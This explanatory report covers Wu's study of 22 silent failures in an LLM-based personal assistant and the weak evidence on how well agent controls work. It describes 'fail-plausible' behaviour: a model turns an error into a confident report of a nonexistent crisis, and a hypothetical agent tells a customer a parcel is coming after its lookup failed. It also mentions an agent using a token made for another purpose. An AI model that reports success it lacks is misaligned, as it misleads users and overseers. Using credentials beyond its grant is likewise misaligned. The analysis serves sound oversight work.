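In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied failures that logs and alerts had missed. Wu runs a personal assistant built from language models, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends summaries to a phone. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu wrote full postmortems (detailed reports on what went wrong and why) of 22 failures that had reached the live system while every automatic check showed no problem.

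The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour failure, the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file that controlled the system's replies, accidentally causing every message from the user to get an empty answer. In the 60-day failure, the operating system silently blocked a backup to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal.

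Only a few of the 22 failures were specific to language models. In one, an error message ended up among the notes a model was supposed to summarise. The model turned it into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered the analysis in the daily digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible", because the user gets a believable report instead of an error.

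The same thing could happen at a support desk or in an operations team. If an order lookup fails and the agent tells the customer that the parcel is on its way, the ticket closes without triggering an alarm. Concierge's assurance that the flight home was still booked is similar, although nobody outside Delta knows what the airline's systems returned to the model.

People caught about 70% of the failures Wu reports by reading the output and thinking it looked wrong. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Wu examined 15 of the failures and found that the existing checks would not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 if they happened again.

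The collection includes only failures that the automatic checks missed, so the zero doesn't show how many others the checks caught. The other figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude, which helped run the system, classified the failures and wrote the paper without an independent reviewer. Failures that nobody has noticed yet are missing, so the true maximum could be well over 60 days.

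Wu discovered that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success every time. Wu found this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check was supposed to catch, and the check still passed. A company can test its own controls the same way. If its gateway is supposed to reject refunds above $100, someone should regularly send a $900 test refund and make sure the gateway rejects it.

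### Why nobody knows how well the controls work

To measure how well a control works, a company has to compare outcomes with and without it. The public record contains almost no such comparisons. OpenAI's test of its confirmation policy is one, but it took place in simulated software and concerned a written instruction. Malik describes an elaborate set of safeguards for Microsoft's network agents but does not report how many bad repairs each one stopped.

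Incident registries can't supply the missing evidence because they rarely record controls that worked, and their reports on controls that failed often omit important details. According to Wang and colleagues, neither AIID nor AIAAIC records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed.

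Comparing a company before and after an incident doesn't work well either. AWS says it added numerous safeguards, including peer review, after the Cost Explorer outage. If no similar outage follows, the reason could be peer review, another safeguard, a better model, or luck, since such outages were already rare.

Companies' public descriptions of their controls don't reliably show what oversight was in place. Telukunta and colleagues rated 35 companies' agent systems from published material and put all of them at the lowest of five levels. But they treated undocumented controls as missing, and few companies publish the details of their security, so the ratings may reflect disclosure more than the controls themselves.

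Companies could collect better data without waiting for a disaster. A shop could log every refund that its gateway rejects and have someone check a sample to estimate how many bad refunds the gateway prevented and how many customers it wrongly turned away. To measure the effect of approval, the shop could require it for a random half of refunds between $50 and $100, then audit both halves.

Railway's API now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so the company could measure the benefit of an undo period by counting how many customers change their minds in that time. To find out how many of those deletions came from agents, it would have to distinguish an agent's request from a script's. It couldn't do so in the PocketOS case because the agent was using a token that Crane's team had created for something else.
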